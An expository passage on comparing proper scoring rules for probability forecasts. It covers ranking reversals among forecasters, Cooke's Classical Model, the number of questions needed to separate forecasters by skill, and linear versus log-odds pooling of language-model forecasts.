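Merkle and Steyvers found ten forecasters who had all answered the same 21 yes/no questions. The table shows their ranks under three rules.

| Forecaster | Quadratic | Logarithmic | α = 9, β = 3 |
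|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The rank correlation between the quadratic and logarithmic orders is only 0.15. Forecaster 1 drops from third to last under the logarithmic rule because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. Giving 1% to something that happens carries a penalty of 4.6 points under this rule, or 0.22 when averaged over 21 questions, which is slightly more than the gap between first and fourth place. Even among the other nine forecasters, the correlation is only 0.38.

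The rule in the last column gives a threshold of 80% about 4,000 times as much weight as one of 20%. Its ranking of the forecasters has a correlation of 0.81 with the quadratic ranking, and most of the difference comes from forecaster 7, who moves from sixth to first. Without forecaster 7, the only difference would be that forecasters 1 and 9 swap places.

Ten people are too few to show how often such changes happen, so Merkle and Steyvers also compared each of 624 forecasters with the average of everyone's forecasts on the questions that person had answered. Under the quadratic rule, the average beat 519 people, or 83%. The share stayed just above 80% whenever α and β were equal, including under the logarithmic rule. With α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, the average beat only 333 people, or 53%.

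That last rule weights a 5% threshold about 80 times as heavily as a 70% threshold. The questions were worded so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. The crowd's average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it gave low probabilities to some changes that did happen, and the rule penalises this heavily. Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend this rule for general use, because it gives nearly equal scores to all forecasts above about 70%.

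They advise choosing the ratio α/(α + β) first, based on the costs of false alarms and misses. For ratios between 0.2 and 0.8, their results changed little when they varied α and β but kept the ratio fixed. However, this comparison included no α below 0.5. The logarithmic rule has α = 0, and it ordered the ten forecasters very differently from the quadratic rule, even though both rules treat "yes" and "no" alike. Knowing the costs is therefore not enough to choose a rule if some forecasts are extreme.

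### Why popular rules often agree

Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that the choice of rule made little difference. Merkle and Steyvers quote Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, who wrote in 1970 that different rules gave essentially the same rankings when based on average scores. Bickel's exam data, with rank correlations of about 0.99, are consistent with this.

In *Scoring rules and survey density forecasts*, Boero, Smith and Wallis (2011) studied forecasts of UK inflation from a Bank of England survey of outside forecasters. Each forecast is a histogram that gives a probability to each of several ranges of inflation. Machete reports that they compared the survey forecasts with those of the Bank's own Monetary Policy Committee, and that the quadratic, logarithmic and ranked probability scores ranked the two sets similarly.

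The choice mattered more for individual forecasters in the survey. The ranked probability score distinguished between them better than the quadratic score did. Boero and colleagues attributed this to the credit the ranked probability score gives for near misses, and concluded that it had clear advantages for these forecasts.

Popular rules often agree because they penalize small errors similarly when the true chance is between 20% and 80%. If the true chance is p and the forecast is off by a small amount e, the expected loss from the error is about ½G″(p)e². For the quadratic rule, with both squared terms counted, G″(p) is 4 everywhere. For the logarithmic rule, it is also 4 at 50% and rises only to 6.25 at 20% and 80%. At 1% it is 101, so a few questions about rare events can dominate the total logarithmic score.

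As Machete showed, the logarithmic rule penalises overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, but the difference between the two penalties shrinks with the cube of the error. If the true chance is 70%, reports of 65% and 75% have logarithmic divergences of 0.0056 and 0.0064, while reports of 50% and 90% have divergences of 0.082 and 0.154. The quadratic rule penalises both reports in each pair equally. The two rules should therefore rank good forecasters of moderately uncertain events in roughly the same order, but they may rank forecasters differently when those forecasters make large errors in different directions.

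Machete cites Savage's remark that any reason for choosing between scoring rules must come from how real people fall short of the ideal. The exam and the world-event questions differ in this respect. Bickel's students had a strong reason to avoid extreme probabilities because their marks depended on the logarithmic rule.

### Which rule best predicts correct yes/no judgements?

Another way to compare rules is to choose a practical goal and see which rule's scores best predict success at it. Douven and Marjieh (2026) chose the goal philosophers call Lockean accuracy. On this view, people believe a claim when their probability for it passes some threshold, and they do well if those beliefs are correct.

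Douven and Marjieh used a large set of probability judgements to compare the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules with absolute error and several power rules. The spherical rule predicted best at lower thresholds and a rule they call Power 3 predicted best at higher ones, while the quadratic and logarithmic rules were rarely best. Much of the rules' success came from rewarding calibration and sharpness (how concentrated the forecasts are), but the spherical and quadratic scores had some predictive power beyond these two.

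The result for the spherical rule makes sense if the lower thresholds are those near 50%, because the rule has most weight there. For yes/no events, its weight at 50% is about twice its weight at 90%. The finding doesn't show that the spherical rule is a better measure of accuracy in general. Absolute error also shows that a score can predict success without encouraging honesty. For yes/no events, it is the linear rule from the first section, which rewards people for claiming certainty.

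Someone who knows the threshold can also score the yes/no judgements directly. In the beta family, this is the limit in which α and β become very large while α/(α + β) stays at the threshold. But the score then ignores how far each forecast was from the threshold.

### The Classical Model and the continuous ranked probability score

Some researchers doubt that proper scores for single questions are suitable for judging experts. In the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991, experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each of several quantities whose true values the organiser knows or will learn. The organiser then weights the experts in a linear pool according to their performance.

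The model measures each expert's statistical accuracy and informativeness separately. If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. Statistical accuracy is the p-value from a test of this pattern, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from it at least as much as this expert did. Informativeness is higher for experts who concentrate their probability in narrow ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two measures, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cutoff.

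Statistical accuracy dominates the product because it can differ between experts by large factors. Suppose two experts each assess ten quantities. For the first expert, four true values fall outside the 90% intervals, two on each side, and the other six split evenly around the medians, which gives a p-value of 0.10. For the second, six fall outside, three on each side, and the other four split evenly, which gives a p-value of 0.002. If they are equally informative, the first expert gets over 50 times the weight of the second.

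Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, argue that rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality. They note that researchers had recently evaluated Covid-19 forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, a related score for intervals, and the Classical Model, which added to the debate. The choice of rule can matter for such forecasts, as Buchweitz and colleagues showed by comparing wide and narrow ones.

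In one of Nane and Cooke's examples, an expert gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses. The expert gets the same total score whether 50 or all 100 tosses land heads, even though 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence against the forecast. A test of the whole record would reveal the problem, but adding up the scores for single tosses can reveal it only if there is a rival forecaster to compare with.

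In Nane and Cooke's other main example, two experts each forecast the chance of rain on 1,000 days, giving each of the probabilities 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% on 100 days. The first expert is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with forecasts below 50% and on 99% of the days with forecasts above 50%. The second expert scores better on average, with −0.18 against −0.34 under the quadratic rule and −0.32 against −0.50 under the logarithmic rule. Nane and Cooke object that this expert is "massively inaccurate statistically".

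Every strictly proper rule, not only these two, ranks the second expert higher. The earlier test with the farmer who pays c to protect a crop shows why. At every cost c, a farmer who takes the forecasts at face value does at least as well with the second expert. At a cost of 0.5, for example, the average saving is 0.245 with the second expert and 0.125 with the first. Better-calibrated forecasts can therefore be less useful. This counts against proper scores only for someone who cares about calibration for its own sake.

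Nane and Cooke make a similar complaint about the continuous ranked probability score. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. One forecaster spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 0.5, and another says the value will be exactly 0.5. Both forecasts have an expected score of −0.25, compared with −0.167 for the true distribution. The second forecaster is almost certain to be wrong, but scores as well as the first because the forecast is narrow and near the middle of the range.

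The score also depends on units, so a quantity measured in large numbers can dominate an expert's total. Nane and Cooke propose replacing each true value with its percentile in the expert's distribution before scoring. This removes the units, but the new score is not proper. It is highest when every true value falls exactly at the expert's median, so it doesn't penalise intervals that are too wide. It also can't detect a bias in one direction, because a value at the 40th percentile scores the same as one at the 60th.

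These ideas were tested on 49 panels with 526 experts and 6,761 forecasts. The table gives the median result across the panels for several ways of weighting the experts. Higher is better in the first two columns, and lower is better in the last. The last column shows the average distance between the pool's median and the true value, as a percentage of the true value.

| Weights | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Error of the median |
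|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.29 | 0.49 | 84% |
| Unit-free ranked probability score | 0.34 | 0.75 | 65% |
| Classical Model | 0.49 | 0.94 | 55% |
| Classical Model, best cutoff | 0.64 | 1.09 | 60% |
| Only the expert with the smallest error | 0.02 | 1.85 | 54% |

The version of the Classical Model in the table lets an expert's weight vary with their informativeness on each quantity. It does better than the alternative score on all three measures, but it uses the first two to set the weights. Nane and Cooke also chose the best cutoff and the expert with the smallest error using the same data they tested them on. The error of the median is a more neutral test, and on it weighting by either score does better than equal weights. The last row shows that making accurate estimates is a different skill from knowing how accurate they are.

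### Luck and sample size

Luck in how the questions turn out can easily outweigh a difference in skill. Suppose the true chance is 50% on every question, and one forecaster always says 50% while another always says 60%. If the score for each question is minus the squared error of the stated probability, the first always scores −0.25, and the second scores −0.16 or −0.36. On average, the second scores 0.01 lower per question, but the standard deviation of their score on a single question is 0.1. MacKay calculates that the second forecaster has about a 16% chance of finishing ahead after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400.

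Nobody knows the true chances in practice, so MacKay compares two forecasters directly. If the root-mean-square difference between their forecasts is d, the standard deviation of the gap between their average scores over N questions is at most d/√N. With d = 0.1 and 100 questions, this bound is 0.01, so the gap should be more than about 0.02 before we conclude that one of them is better.

We can use the same bound to estimate how many questions it takes to separate two imperfect forecasters. Suppose one is typically off by a and the other by a larger amount b, and their errors are unrelated. Their expected gap is b² − a², and their forecasts differ by about √(a² + b²). The gap is twice its standard deviation when

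N = 4(a² + b²)/(b² − a²)².

| Typical error of the better forecaster | Typical error of the worse forecaster | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 points | 400 |
| 10 points | 20 points | 220 |
| 10 points | 15 points | 830 |
| 10 points | 12 points | 5,000 |

These figures are for events with a chance near 50%. If the chance is 10% or 90%, the variance is 36% as large, and so is the number of questions needed. Even then, it takes about 1,800 questions to distinguish forecasters with typical errors of 10 and 12 points, and the worse forecaster would still finish ahead about one time in 44.

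Using a different strictly proper rule would not much reduce the number of questions needed to detect the gap. For small errors on events with the same true chance, the expected gap and its standard deviation are both proportional to G″(p), so the number needed is the same under every smooth rule. The rules differ only in how they weight events with different chances and how they treat large errors.

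MacKay's own tournament covered the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup. MacKay won it with an average score of −0.298, by a margin of 0.002. A rule of thumb is that a winner needs a margin of about 0.02, so the win was probably luck. MacKay estimates that the rankings of the top 15 to 20 players were accurate only to within about three to five places either way.

The same calculation applies to the ten forecasters of world events. If two of them typically differed by 20 percentage points, the standard deviation of the gap between their average quadratic scores over 21 questions could be as large as 0.044. The forecasters in second to seventh place were all within 0.06 of each other, so another 21 questions could easily have put them in a different order, even under the same rule. More questions would reduce this uncertainty, but as Patton showed, different rules could still rank the forecasters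 differently.

### Linear and log-odds pooling on real questions

A scoring rule's matching pool has a guarantee that holds for any forecasts, but the guarantee doesn't determine which pool will score best on real questions. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares linear and log-odds pools of forecasts by large language models. The forecasts came from ForecastBench, which collects questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and other data, and scores the models once the answers are known.

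They arranged 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, with more than 1,000 shared yes/no questions in each. In every group they set aside the model with the best quadratic score, then pooled each pair of the remaining models, which gave 1,121 pairs. They learned the coefficients for each pair on half of the questions and tested the pool on the other half. The table shows how often each pool succeeded.

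| Pool | At least as good as the best model | Within 5% of the best model or better | At least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, learned | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds, learned | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |
| Linear, equal weights | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds, equal weights | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |

With equal weights, neither pool was clearly better. Linear pooling matched the best model slightly more often, and log-odds pooling came within 5% of it slightly more often. Learning the coefficients improved both pools, linear pooling much more. Adding more models helped little. At least one learned linear pool matched the best model in 11 of the 16 groups with two members, 12 with three and 11 with four or five.

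Learned linear pooling may owe its lead to recalibration rather than to averaging probabilities. Peng and colleagues required the coefficients to be nonnegative but not to add up to one, so their pools could also recalibrate the forecasts. With coefficients of 0.4 each, for example, two forecasts of 50% become a linear pool of 40%. The log-odds pool stays at 50% whatever the coefficients are, because the log-odds of 50% are zero. Linear pooling could therefore correct models that generally gave too much probability to "yes", while log-odds pooling could not correct this at 50%. In a control experiment, recalibrating single models did not generally account for the success of weaker pairs, but this result does not explain why linear pooling beat log-odds pooling.

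Peng and colleagues also used the quadratic score both to learn the coefficients and to test the results, and the linear pool is the one that matches that score. The logarithmic score might have given a different result. The 1,121 pairs share models and questions, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials would.

The results also varied by subject. Learned linear pooling did especially well on finance questions, where the best single models averaged between −0.210 and −0.247. Always forecasting 50% would have scored −0.25, so those models had little skill for the pool to match. On politics questions, the best models scored between −0.075 and −0.111, and the pools matched them less often.
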